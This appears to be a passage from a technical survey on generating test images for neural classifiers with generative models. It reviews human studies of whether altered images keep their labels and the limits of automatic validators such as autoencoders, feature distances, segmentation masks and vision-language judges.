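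Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that the larger initial step led to more invalid images or lost labels. This is evidence against larger steps always doing more harm, but the two settings often produced failures from different seeds. The larger step produced failures from nearly all seeds, while the smaller step did so from only some, presumably those whose images were easiest to misclassify. Weissl and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far their method changes the added layers at each update. People rated the images produced at higher rates as less realistic, while very low rates took up to 20 minutes per image. They measured realism in that experiment, so it doesn't show how many labels were lost.

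### Controls meant to keep the content fixed

The simplest control is clamping. Maryam and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest values in each generator's codes and cut off any mutated value outside those limits. They concluded from preliminary experiments that this was essential for valid images. But clamping checks each number separately, so it can allow a very unusual combination. For a code of 100 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the typical distance from the origin is about 10. If the limits are −4 and 4, a code with every number at 4 passes, although its distance from the origin is 40. More importantly for the label, the codes for 5s and 6s both lie within the limits, so clamping can't stop one digit from turning into another.

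Conditioning specifies the class directly by giving the generator the desired label as a second input. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) explains that an early search of this kind assumes people would say the image shows class c for any c and any code z drawn from the generator's usual distribution. If that were true, the program could vary z within that distribution and count every output other than c as a real mistake. Only a perfect generator would satisfy this assumption, and a search may move towards codes that are rare in the usual distribution.

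A generator trained to fool a classifier can also earn its reward by drawing a different class from the one requested. For example, if developers request 5s and reward the generator when the classifier answers 6, it can simply draw ordinary 6s. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) warns of this possibility and therefore counts an attack as successful only if people see the requested class in the image and the classifier gives the intended wrong answer.

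*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), the early search mentioned above, adds a second classifier as a safeguard. As *AT-GAN* (2019) sets it out, the program looks for the code that minimises

λ₁ × distance penalty − λ₂ × log C(expected label) − log f(best other label)

f is the confidence of the classifier under test, C is the confidence of the second classifier, and the two λ values set the weight of each safeguard. The penalty is zero as long as every number in the code stays within a fixed distance of its starting value. The middle term favours images that the second classifier still assigns to the expected class. This gives the search some information about content, which Maryam and colleagues' score lacks. However, the second classifier can make mistakes, and *AT-GAN* notes that an image it assigns to the expected class may still not look realistic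 to people. The original experiments therefore had online workers label each image, with an "N/A" button for images that belonged to no class.

In diffusion models that take a text prompt, raising a setting called the guidance scale makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety and sometimes their quality. Maryam and colleagues used 3.5 to generate seeds and 1.4 during mutation. They say this choice helps the image keep its label during mutation, but by their own description of the setting, the lower value should weaken the prompt's influence at that stage. They did not report a comparison of different values, so the effect on labels remains uncertain.

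Truncation moves a code towards the generator's average code. Merabishvili and colleagues studied it in StyleGAN2, which first converts the random input into an intermediate code w. With w̄ as the average of these codes, truncation replaces w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 the code stays as it is, and at ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. Codes near the average tend to produce more typical but less varied images.

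The researchers used truncation in two searches. The first, style mixing, generates an image at a chosen ψ and picks a rival class to which the classifier gives a high probability. It then blends part of the rival's code into the original and repeatedly halves the range of possible blends to find the smallest one that changes the classifier's prediction. The image must also stay close to the original on two automatic similarity measures. The second search uses truncation alone, starting at ψ = 1 and lowering ψ in stages until the prediction changes.

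Repeatedly halving the interval largely solves the problem of long steps. In the invented example, the improved classifier changed its answer somewhere between 1.9 and 2.0. A program that kept halving this interval would try 1.95, 1.925 and then 1.9375, which is in the range where the classifier is wrong. This works only if the classifier changes its answer before people do.

For each setting, two assessors looked at 25 images that had changed the classifier's answer. They saw each image's original class and decided whether the image was a valid example of it. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

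| Search and setting | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style mixing, no truncation | 44% | 92% | 52% |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 96% | 68% |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 68% | 100% | 64% |
| Style mixing, ψ adapted to each seed | 60% | 88% | 52% |
| Truncation alone | 76% | 100% | 64% |

Moderate truncation helped most on MNIST, where the number of accepted images rose from 11 to 20 out of 25. On CIFAR-10 it rose by only four, and on Fashion MNIST there was little room for improvement. At ψ = 0.6, the accepted images were less varied on all three datasets. The adaptive setting lowers ψ for each seed only until the image passes the automatic checks. On MNIST it needed about 11 seeds for each accepted failure, compared with 46 without truncation, but on CIFAR-10 it needed almost as many seeds as without truncation.

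The assessors rejected 14 of the 25 untruncated MNIST images even though the search looked for the smallest effective blend. Long steps therefore can't be the only cause of lost meaning. Some of these images may have been unreadable from the start, because the seeds only had to satisfy the classifier. The acceptance rates may also be too high, since assessors who know the intended class can find it in an ambiguous shape more easily than people who have to name the class themselves.

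Weissl and colleagues returned to using pixel distance to control how much an image changes. Their method minimises the distance between the new image and the generator's first version of it, plus the classifier's error with respect to a chosen wrong class. Twenty people judged ImageNet pictures made with this method and two earlier ones, all of which stop once the classifier is wrong. They saw the original class in 79% of cases for the new method, 46% for the search of Maryam and colleagues and 29% for Mimicry, a GAN-based method that blends codes from two classes. The comparison suggests that limiting pixel changes while altering the generator helps to preserve labels, but the 46% figure is weak evidence because it rests on only four images.

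## How often do people find that the label survived?

Riccio and Tonella were the first to show people the output of several test generators and check whether the seed's label had survived. In their study and the few that followed, the share of labels that survived depends heavily on the images, the tools and how the question was asked.

### Five tools and 220 assessors

Of the five tools that Riccio and Tonella compared, DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. DeepXplore covers part of an image with random pixels, alters random squares, or makes the whole image lighter or darker. DLFuzz adds noise. Sinvad changes the latent code of a generative model, and Feature Perturbations changes the values that a generative model's first layers compute. DeepJanus redraws a digit as curves, moves their control points, and converts the drawing back into pixels.

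Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of a handwritten 5 (from MNIST) and 100 of a 5 on a photographed house number (from SVHN). All except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to draw a photograph, also produced 20 images of a pizza in the style of ImageNet. The 220 assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and two of them judged each image. For each digit image, they chose a number from 0 to 9 or said that the image did not show a digit.

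| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | Pizza: valid | Pizza: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

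The percentages for validity leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed. The percentages for labels are shares of the valid images only.

House numbers gave the worst results, with an average of 38% of valid images keeping their label across the five tools. Sinvad had the second-highest validity on this dataset but tied for the lowest rate of label preservation. The two assessors agreed on 74 of its 100 images and judged 67 of those valid, but only about 6 of the 67 still showed the original digit, 5. A tester who trusted the tool would therefore have recorded 100 failures, of which the assessors confirmed about 6.

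The 9% is also close to the 10% a person would score by guessing among ten digits, so it is not enough alone to separate images that clearly show another digit from images that left people guessing. Riccio and Tonella do give a clear example of a changed digit, the house-number 5 that became a 1.

Pixel tools and generative tools tend to spoil images in different ways. DeepXplore had the lowest validity on handwritten digits because its brightness setting turned some of them almost entirely white or black, but most of the readable ones were still 5s. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations almost always produced a readable digit, but only a little more than half of those were still 5s. A reviewer who checks only whether an image is readable will reject DeepXplore's nearly blank images but miss the digits that changed.

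DLFuzz's fall from 99% on handwritten digits to 50% on house numbers is harder to explain, since it only adds noise. House numbers are small, blurred and often have part of a neighbouring digit in the frame, so noise may be enough to make people misread them. The pixel tools also set no limit on the total change, or limit only each step, so the noise can build up. But some of the original 5s may already have been hard to read. Apart from one very easy attention check, the surveys showed only generated images, so it is unknown how often the same people would have misread an unaltered house number.

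### From reported failures to real ones

Maryam and colleagues used the same kind of survey to compare three types of generator, with 364 assessors, again two per image. They published the number of images at each stage. The true share is the proportion of reported failures that were real, calculated by dividing the number of images that kept their label by the number of reported failures.

The table shows this for the larger of the two initial step sizes. Each cell gives the number of reported failures, then how many of these were valid, then how many of the valid ones kept their label. The last two rows are ImageNet classes.

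| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 (36%) | 96 → 67 → 42 (44%) | 87 → 35 → 12 (14%) |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 (12%) | 83 → 30 → 15 (18%) | 95 → 22 → 4 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 (10%) | 69 → 22 → 5 (7%) | 87 → 54 → 37 (43%) |
| Teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 (64%) | 85 → 71 → 23 (27%) | 87 → 82 → 46 (53%) |
| Pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 (60%) | 99 → 86 → 44 (44%) | 73 → 73 → 63 (86%) |

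Across the whole table, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 reported failures, about a third. The rates in individual cells range from 4% to 86%, so the average depends on which datasets the researchers included.

A high share can still mean few useful tests. The autoencoder's 64% for teddy bears amounts to nine images, because the classifier recognised only 14 of the autoencoder's 100 starting images as teddy bears. The diffusion model had a lower share but produced 46 confirmed failures.

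The smaller step did not always give a higher true share. With the diffusion model, moving from the smaller step to the larger one raised the true share from 45% to 53% for teddy bears and from 37% to 43% for CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 92% to 86% for pizza. The largest change was on house numbers, where the larger step raised the reported failures from 66 to 95 but cut the confirmed ones from 15 to 4, so a tester who compared the two settings by reported failures would have chosen the worse one.

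These rates reflect both labels lost to the perturbation and labels that were wrong from the start. With GANs and diffusion models, only the classifier has checked the starting image. If that image never looked like a house-number 5, the final image still counts as having lost that label. Separating the two causes would require people to label the starting images too.

### Newer methods and smaller panels

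Later studies tested methods designed to control the image more closely. HyNeA, the diffusion method by Weissl and colleagues, kept the original class in 79% of cases, compared with 46% for the search by Maryam and colleagues (listed as GIFTbench) and 29% for Mimicry.

The survey consisted of two batches of 22 generated images. Each batch had one HyNeA image and one Mimicry image for each of ten ImageNet classes, plus two GIFTbench images, one of a pizza and one of a teddy bear. Eleven people gave valid responses for one batch and nine for the other. They also rated realism from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. HyNeA scored 0.75, GIFTbench 0.44 and Mimicry 0.39. People answered "unsure" about the class in 2.5% of cases for HyNeA and 7.5% for each of the others.

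HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large and statistically significant, though it rests on 20 images from each method. Its lead over GIFTbench is also significant, but GIFTbench had only four images in the survey. Maryam and colleagues had tested the same search on far more images, using pizzas and teddy bears, and people confirmed 109 of 160 failures (68%) at the larger step. The lower figure could reflect the two studies' different classifiers and survey questions, or chance.

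The participants did not agree very well with one another either. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Averaging over about ten people per image makes each image's result steadier, but it doesn't make up for having few images.

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) covers an earlier evaluation of Mimicry on five datasets, with about 20 valid respondents per dataset and ten images per tool. Participants ticked every class they could recognise. On handwritten digits, Mimicry scored 46% for the original class and 42% for the rival class it blended in. These scores are close to the tool's goal of finding images balanced between two classes, so low label preservation is partly a result of its design.

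That evaluation also remeasured Sinvad and DeepJanus. DeepJanus scored 69% for label preservation on handwritten digits, where Riccio and Tonella had found 93%, and 33% on house numbers, where they had found 9%. The earlier study started only from 5s, while the later one covered all ten digits, and a 5 may be easier or harder than other digits to turn into something else. The studies also used different stopping points for their searches and different ways of counting survey answers.

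### What counts as an answer

Two people often disagree about a doubtful image, and the studies handle this differently. Riccio and Tonella discarded such images before calculating validity. Maryam and colleagues kept them in the total, so a disputed image counts the same as an invalid one. The two assessors in the study by Merabishvili and colleagues discussed each disagreement until they agreed. Weissl and colleagues averaged over all participants.

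The share of images that kept their label can change considerably depending on whether disputed images are counted. Of the 20 pizza images from Sinvad, the assessors agreed on ten. They judged six of those valid and still saw a pizza in five, which is 50% of the images they agreed on but 25% of the failures the tool reported. For DLFuzz on house numbers, the same two calculations give 48% and 35%. The lower figures give the share of reported failures that people have confirmed. They don't show that the rest were false alarms, since some of the disputed images may have kept their label.

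Sinvad's 83% for pizzas in the first table comes from those same six images. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. Its 9% on house numbers is less uncertain, with an interval of roughly 4% to 18%.

The wording of the question also matters. When people have to name a digit without a hint, their answers can easily show that it has changed. *XMutant* (2025), which presents another test generator, describes a survey in which ten participants chose a digit from 0 to 9 or marked the image as unrecognisable. A single answer therefore covers both validity and label preservation. This is hard to do for ImageNet because people can't pick from a list of 1,000 classes. Riccio and Tonella offered four options: the expected class, the class the classifier had named, another real object, or no real object. Maryam and colleagues offered eleven, including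 the eight classes the classifier most often named. But a short list that includes the expected class gives people a hint.

Weissl and colleagues named a class and asked people whether it was present. Three of their ten classes were sharks and two were rays, and someone asked about a tiger shark may well say yes to any shark, so such a survey can miss a change from one species to another. A photograph can also contain two things. If it shows a pizza on a large plate, a person who says there is a pizza is right, but a classifier that answers "plate" has not made much of a mistake.

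Crowd workers may also answer carelessly. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* recruited 30 people per dataset and discarded about a third of them for failing the attention check. Someone who clicks at random on eleven options will, on average, name some digit ten times out of eleven but the expected digit only once. Careless answers therefore lower measured label preservation much more than measured validity, which is the pattern Sinvad's images showed.

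Carelessness and poor photographs can't explain most of the failures to recognise the label. Riccio and Tonella mixed images from all the tools in every survey, so the same pool of workers judged them all. On handwritten digits, they recognised the 5 in 99% of DLFuzz's valid images and 58% of Sinvad's. On house numbers, they saw a 5 in 79% of DeepXplore's valid images, so carelessness and poor photographs alone can account for wrong answers in at most about a fifth of cases, unless Sinvad's images were harder to read to begin with.

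### Why the rates do not carry over

If false alarms make up more of the reports for better classifiers, the true share should be lower where accuracy is higher. The classifiers that Maryam and colleagues tested had accuracies of 99% on MNIST, 95% on house numbers, 86% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet. The diffusion model's results roughly fit this pattern, with true shares of 14% and 4% on the two datasets of digits and 43% or more on the others. The GAN's results don't fit it, since its true share was as high on MNIST as on pizzas, and lowest on CIFAR-10.

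How well the generator suits the images seems to matter at least as much. The diffusion model was trained on colour photographs before the researchers adapted it to each dataset, and they suspect that it suited grey digits poorly. The GAN for the small datasets was much simpler than the one for ImageNet, and it worked better on digits than on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. DeepJanus, which uses no neural generator, shows the same dependence. Its curves represent a pen stroke on a black background well but reduce a photographed house number to a black and white outline.

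Riccio and Tonella attribute Sinvad's poor results partly to the fact that Sinvad, unlike Feature Perturbations, doesn't use clamping. But Maryam and colleagues clamped the codes of all three of their generators, and on house numbers the true share didn't exceed 23% for any combination of generator and step size.

Even the choice of class can change the rate a great deal. With the same diffusion model, classifier type and step size, 86% of the valid pizza images kept their label, but only 56% of the valid teddy bear images did. A survey that used only pizzas, as the first one did, would have given a much more favourable picture of ImageNet as a whole. The rate can also vary within a class. Feature Perturbations and the GAN search of Maryam and colleagues both used BigGAN, a large image generator, to make pizzas that fooled similar classifiers. All 20 images from Feature Perturbations kept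 their label, compared with 44 of the 86 valid images from the GAN search. The gap could be due to the methods, which alter different parts of the generator, or to the surveys, which offered different options.

Most of this evidence comes from images of 28×28 or 32×32 pixels, and the larger photographs cover only a few classes. A team testing a pedestrian detector or a medical classifier therefore has no published rate to apply to its own failures. It can measure the rate by having people label a random sample of the reported failures. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish a true rate of 4% from one of 43%, but not 43% from 53%. The team would have to measure again after retraining the system, because the search would then stop at different images.

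## Can software check that the meaning survived?

Labelling a new sample of images by hand after every retraining is slow, so researchers have built validators that accept or reject generated images automatically. Most compute a score for each image and compare it with a threshold. Others give the image and a question to a vision-language model, which outputs a text answer.

| Check | What it measures | Uses the seed | A change it can miss |
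|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruction error** | How accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the altered image | No | A 5 that has become a clear 6 |
| **Feature distance** | How far the image has moved in a pretrained network's internal representation | Yes | A short stroke that closes a loop |
| **Segmentation masks** | How much the area covered by one kind of object has changed | Yes | Anything that happens to other objects |
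| **Vision-language model** | The model's answer to a written question | If supplied | Detail that the model misreads |

### Rebuilding the image

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the classifier under test. This kind of network reconstructs images less accurately when they are unlike those it was trained on. Theirs outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel. Their validator uses these to calculate how probable the image's actual pixel values are, and rejects the image if that probability is below a threshold.

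To set the threshold, the researchers ran the autoencoder on real digits and on images it should reject, then chose the value that best separated the two sets. For handwritten digits, the images to reject were small pictures of clothing, and the threshold separated them almost perfectly, with an F-measure of 0.99 (1 would mean no errors). But telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than telling a readable 5 from an unreadable one. They also avoided testing on CIFAR-10, because an autoencoder trained on its photographs can give house numbers a higher probability than it should.

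Riccio and Tonella call this validator DAIV and compare it with SelfOracle, which Tonella had helped build for driving systems. SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder but needs no examples of bad images. It fits a distribution to the reconstruction errors of the training images, and the tester chooses what share of ordinary images to reject. If the tester chooses 1%, for example, the threshold is the error that 1% of the fitted distribution exceeds. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

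A validator that relies on an autoencoder's reconstruction error can reject a readable image or accept one whose meaning has changed. Suppose a perturbation brightens 600 background pixels in an image of a 5 by 0.1. An autoencoder trained only on black backgrounds will rebuild those pixels as black, which adds 600 × 0.1² = 6 to the squared error, although anyone can still read the 5. Suppose another perturbation turns 20 pixels white and closes the lower loop, so that the 5 becomes a 6. The autoencoder was trained on thousands of 6s, so it can rebuild the new stroke and the error hardly rises.

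An image's fit to the training distribution therefore doesn't show whether it kept its label. Neither validator uses the seed or the expected label, so a clean 6 gets the same score whether it started as a 6 or a 5.

Dola and colleagues built their validator, DAIV, to examine neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level for at least one test image. Testers use it to measure how thoroughly a test exercises a network. In conventional software, invalid inputs mostly run error-handling code, but a neural network processes every image with the same neurons. On a small digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid images from the tool DeepXplore activated 36 neurons. Adding 100 invalid images raised that number to 42, so a tester could increase coverage with images that DAIV rejects.

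Across eight classifiers, three tools and four coverage measures, invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. But the validator, DAIV, rejected every image from one of the tools, DeepConcolic, so those comparisons had no valid images. "Invalid" also meant only that DAIV's autoencoder had rejected the image. When Riccio and Tonella later asked people about handwritten digits made by another of the tools, DLFuzz, both assessors could read 59 of the images that DAIV rejected. The coverage study shows that unfamiliar images raise coverage, but some of those images may have been good tests.

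### How much does 78% agreement mean?

Riccio and Tonella report that the two validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average. The result is less favourable if we add up their published counts for the 914 images on which both assessors agreed.

| | Readable images rejected | Unreadable images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **DAIV** | 216 of 819 | 40 of 95 |
| **SelfOracle** | 107 of 819 | 29 of 95 |

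Most rejections were mistakes. About nine in ten images were readable, so a program that accepted every image would have scored about 88%, using the same averaging method as the 78% figure.

Most of the correct rejections also came from one set, DeepJanus's house numbers. The validators rejected nearly all of these black and white outlines, including 46 that people could read. In the other sets, DAIV rejected 10 of the 65 unreadable images and SelfOracle rejected none. A stricter threshold would have made SelfOracle reject more images, probably including more readable ones.

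DAIV did worst on the handwritten digits from DeepXplore, with 11% accuracy. It rejected 65 of the 75 readable images and accepted all 18 unreadable ones. An autoencoder can probably rebuild the nearly blank digits easily. Many of the readable digits had backgrounds that were not fully black, which the autoencoder had never learned to rebuild.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 70 images, including six in which people saw no real object. Riccio and Tonella explain that the autoencoders had learned so many small-scale textures from this varied collection that they could rebuild almost anything. DAIV's bad examples for ImageNet were photographs of celebrities' faces, and it rebuilt many of those well, so no threshold cleanly separated the faces from the ImageNet images.

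These counts only concern whether an image is readable. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, although the assessors confirmed the original 5 in only about six of them. Riccio and Tonella suggest also training validators on slightly noisy images, which could reduce wrong rejections, and adding information about meaning collected from people. Only the added information could help catch images that have lost their original label.

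### Distance between features

A validator that compares the altered image with its seed can at least detect that a 5 has changed. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, measure such a difference for their test generator, LATTE. LATTE takes the latent codes of a seed and an "anchor" (an image from another class), moves the seed's code part of the way towards the anchor's, and turns the result into an image.

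Duan and colleagues then run the seed and the new image through DINOv2, a network that has learned to represent pictures without using labels. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, written φ, and the semantic drift between the two is

drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between φ(seed) and φ(new image)

The drift is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Duan and colleagues report these averages for three test generators.

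| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LATTE** | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.066 |
| **Sinvad** | 0.135 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| **Mimicry** | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.114 |

LATTE's figures are for codes moved three tenths of the way to the anchor. Moving them halfway produced more failures but raised the drift on handwritten digits to about 0.29. Beyond halfway, the images increasingly resembled the anchor, so the researchers chose three tenths as a compromise.

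The measure ranks the tools consistently, but it doesn't show how many labels remained correct. Duan and colleagues describe it as a measure of closeness to the seed and report no human labels for the images. They also treat a changed answer as a sign of instability instead of a definite mistake, which is a weaker claim than most tool developers make.

A drift of 0.112 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary images are. Two 5s in different handwriting might have a higher drift than a 5 and the 6 made by closing its loop. Any threshold would then either reject good 5s or accept the 6. Tramèr and colleagues' lemma rules out a distance that matches human labels perfectly, but an imperfect one could be useful if someone calibrated it against people's answers for the images being checked.

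### Comparing the road before and after

A validator can also leave most of the image unchecked. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu et al., 2024) used diffusion models to restyle driving-simulator images, for example as a desert or a forest. The systems under test only had to keep a car in its lane, so the restyling needed to preserve only the shape of the road.

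Their validator uses a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class. It turns the original and restyled pictures into masks, with the road in white and everything else in black. The OC-TSS (One Class – Targeted Semantic Segmentation) score measures how similar the two masks are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for a perfect match. To choose a threshold, the researchers sorted 150 simulator images into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and compared scores within and between the groups. After inspecting some borderline cases, they settled on 0.9.

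They then showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether both images showed a road with the same shape and direction of turn. The validator had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the rest. For 87 pairs, at least two thirds of the participants gave the same answer.

| | Same road | Different road | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **54 accepted pairs** | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| **54 rejected pairs** | 16 | 20 | 18 |

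Among the 87 pairs with a consensus, 3 of the 51 accepted pairs (6%) showed a different road, and 16 of the 36 rejected pairs (44%) showed the same road. Baresi and colleagues report the first error rate as 3% because they divide by all 87 pairs. A tester who uses only accepted images needs the 6% figure. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 2% to 16%, because there are so few pairs.

The share of all invalid images that the validator accepts depends on how many images it accepts in normal use. The table can't show this share, because the researchers chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected pairs. Baresi and colleagues report validity rates from 52% to 99% for their image-editing methods. If these are acceptance rates, we can estimate the share by applying the survey's error rates to 1,000 images. If the validator accepts 520, about 31 of them show a different road, and it rejects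 another 267 that do, so it accepts 10% of the invalid images. If it accepts 990, about 58 of them are invalid and it rejects only 6 invalid images, so the share is 91%.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic. Inpainting, the method with the highest validity rate, repaints only the road's surroundings, so fewer of its accepted images should be wrong. However, the survey combined all three methods, and the published table doesn't give separate error rates.

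Baresi and colleagues consider wrong rejections less serious because they mainly waste time, but such rejections could also bias the test. The threshold was set using ordinary simulator pictures, while the segmentation network has to find the road in a dust storm or at night. If the network fails on the same pictures that would confuse a lane-keeping system, the validator removes some of the most useful tests.

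### Asking a vision-language model

A tester can use a vision-language model to check an image's label, for example by asking which digit the image shows. The tester can also have the model compare the image with its seed or check one detail, and can change the question without training a new network. Several recent studies have compared such models' judgments with people's, mostly for scoring the output of image generators.

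Automatic judges agree closely with people when the question has a clear answer. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, the two agreed on 95.3% of 365 pass-or-fail questions about the generated images. *BabyVision* (2026) reports 96.1% agreement on 280 pictures in which an image generator had marked its answer to a visual puzzle. The automatic judge also received the original puzzle and a correct solution made by a person, so it only had to compare the marked picture with the solution.

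Without such help, automatic judges can agree with people much less often. On the 117 *GenOlympiad* questions that required specific evidence, the judge matched people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% when given that evidence. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) studied subtler questions about the values that images convey. Automatic and human majorities agreed 64.1% of the time on whether to accept a proposed piece of evidence, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.124.

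The choice of model also matters. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four judges with expert labels on 2,400 generated images and found agreement (kappa) ranging from 0.47 to 0.81. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), a judge's scores correlated strongly with people's scores overall (0.87), but agreement was weaker where the result depended on the shapes of written characters and fine layout. This is discouraging for altered digits, because one short stroke can change the answer.

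None of these studies used images that a search had altered to fool a classifier. Their figures come from ordinary generated images, so a judge could do worse on the borderline images that test generators produce.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to all these checks is that they are circular. Testers use a validator because they don't trust one learned model to interpret unusual images, yet the validator usually relies on another learned model. That second model may have the same weaknesses, so when a search finds images that fool the system, they may fool the validator too.

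A validator could classify each altered image itself and accept a reported failure only if its answer matches the expected label. An exact copy of the system under test would reject every failure, because the search returns only images on which that system's answer has changed. A validator that shares only some of the system's mistakes would reject the true failures those mistakes cause. It would also count some failures as passes, such as when a 3 has become a 5 and both models still answer 3. Both effects make the system look more reliable than it is.

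Validators based on reconstruction have a different form of the problem. Sinvad and the two validators all use generative models trained on the same kind of data, and the validators accepted at least 97% of Sinvad's images on every dataset, including ImageNet images in which people saw no real object. Sinvad's images did well on what the validators measure, even though Sinvad did not search for images that would pass.

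Dola and colleagues did include the validator in a search. Their improved version of DeepXplore changes an image to increase

test objective + λ × reconstruction probability

where λ sets the weight of the second term. It keeps an image only if the classifier fails and the probability exceeds the validator's threshold. This produced 5.6 times as many valid images as the original tool on handwritten digits, and the researchers report that it generates only valid ones. But the autoencoder that guided the search also judged the result, so that claim is true by construction. An unreadable image that the autoencoder rates too highly satisfies both conditions, and the search has no reason to avoid it.

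One option is to use a validator that played no part in the search, preferably a different kind of model trained on different data. The search is then not directly rewarded for exploiting that validator's errors, but two separately built models can still make the same mistakes. Reznik and colleagues kept 17 robust classifiers out of their search, and these still agreed with individual people less often than people agreed with one another. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, added a judge from another company because its main judge had also drafted the reference descriptions. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) used a Gemini model to grade output that came partly from other Gemini models, and could not rule out that the grader favoured them.

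Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) studied 14 language models that checked labels, without images. All 14 missed the same 26% of invalid labels, and only 2% were caught by all 14. If their mistakes had been independent and every label equally difficult, each model would have had to miss about 91% of invalid labels for all 14 to miss 26%, and they would almost never have all caught the same one. Some labels must therefore have been hard for all the models and others easy. The three judges in *GenOlympiad* agreed with one another more than 96% of the time, but that doesn't prove they were right.

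A better answer is to give the validator a narrower question, because its task can then be easier than the system's. A lane-keeping system has to choose a steering angle, while Baresi and colleagues' validator only has to compare two outlines of a road. The validator can also use a larger and slower model, because it doesn't have to run in a moving car. But it checks only what the tester thought to include, and even a narrow question can be hard, as the survey's 44% of wrong rejections shows.

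### Sending doubtful images to people

Validators can also use human help. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that detects damage to power lines. To test its software for Canadian weather, the company had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to photographs taken in South Korea. Some of the resulting images were too obscured to use, and others had snowflakes in implausible places.

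The HiL-TV method uses active learning to label pairs of original and altered images as valid or invalid. A person first labels some of the pairs, and a small classifier learns to predict these labels from 13 measures, including reconstruction error, feature similarity and a comparison of segmentation masks. The classifier then labels the remaining pairs for which its confidence is high enough. From the others, the program picks a random batch for a person to label, retrains the classifier and repeats the process until every pair has a label.

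To measure accuracy, two trained labellers first checked the images for distortions and missing parts. Experts at the company then checked that any defect, such as a cracked insulator, had survived and that no new one had appeared. The reference labels therefore covered the meaning that the company's software depends on. About 54% of the 6,493 pairs were valid.

The method reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%. These figures count the hand-labelled pairs as correct, because the researchers took the "human" answers from their reference labels. All the errors are therefore in the pairs that the program labelled. In the 19.5% setting, the program labelled the other 80.5% of the pairs, so its accuracy on them was 1 − 0.04/0.805, or about 95%.

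That is a good result, but it would probably be harder to achieve in practice, because the researchers discarded the roughly 13% of images on which the two labellers disagreed, and their simulated person never made a mistake. On a public collection of altered CIFAR-10 photographs, people had to label 48.8% of the pairs to reach 96%, and the program was right on about 92% of the rest. The labels there distinguished only cars from everything else, so an image that changed from a cat to a ship would still have counted as valid.

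Even without active learning, the classifier that combined many measures was on average 15% more accurate than a threshold on reconstruction error alone, given the same number of hand labels. But neither collection contained images from a search for failures, so the study doesn't show how the method would handle images selected to fool a model.

Active learning also only partly answers the circularity objection. The program refers only low-confidence images to a person, so nobody sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. People can find such mistakes by checking a random sample of the images the validator accepted. If they check 100 and find no errors, the true error rate among accepted images is probably below 3%. To estimate how many good tests the validator discards, they also have to check a random sample of the rejected images. Combining the two samples correctly requires knowing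 how many images the validator accepted and rejected in total. A record of those totals would also have settled how many invalid road images passed validation in Baresi and colleagues' study.

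## What counts as meaning in driving scenes and sensor streams?

Comparing road outlines before and after an edit is a reasonable check for a lane-keeping system, because the correct steering depends mostly on the road's shape. Other driving tasks depend on more of the scene. The correct output may be a box around a pedestrian, the distance to the next car or a braking command. An edit can change any of these without changing the class of any object.

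### When the right answer is a place or an action

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. Testers compare that box with a reference box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* that, in standard practice, a detection counts if the IoU is at least 0.7 for a car or 0.5 for a pedestrian.

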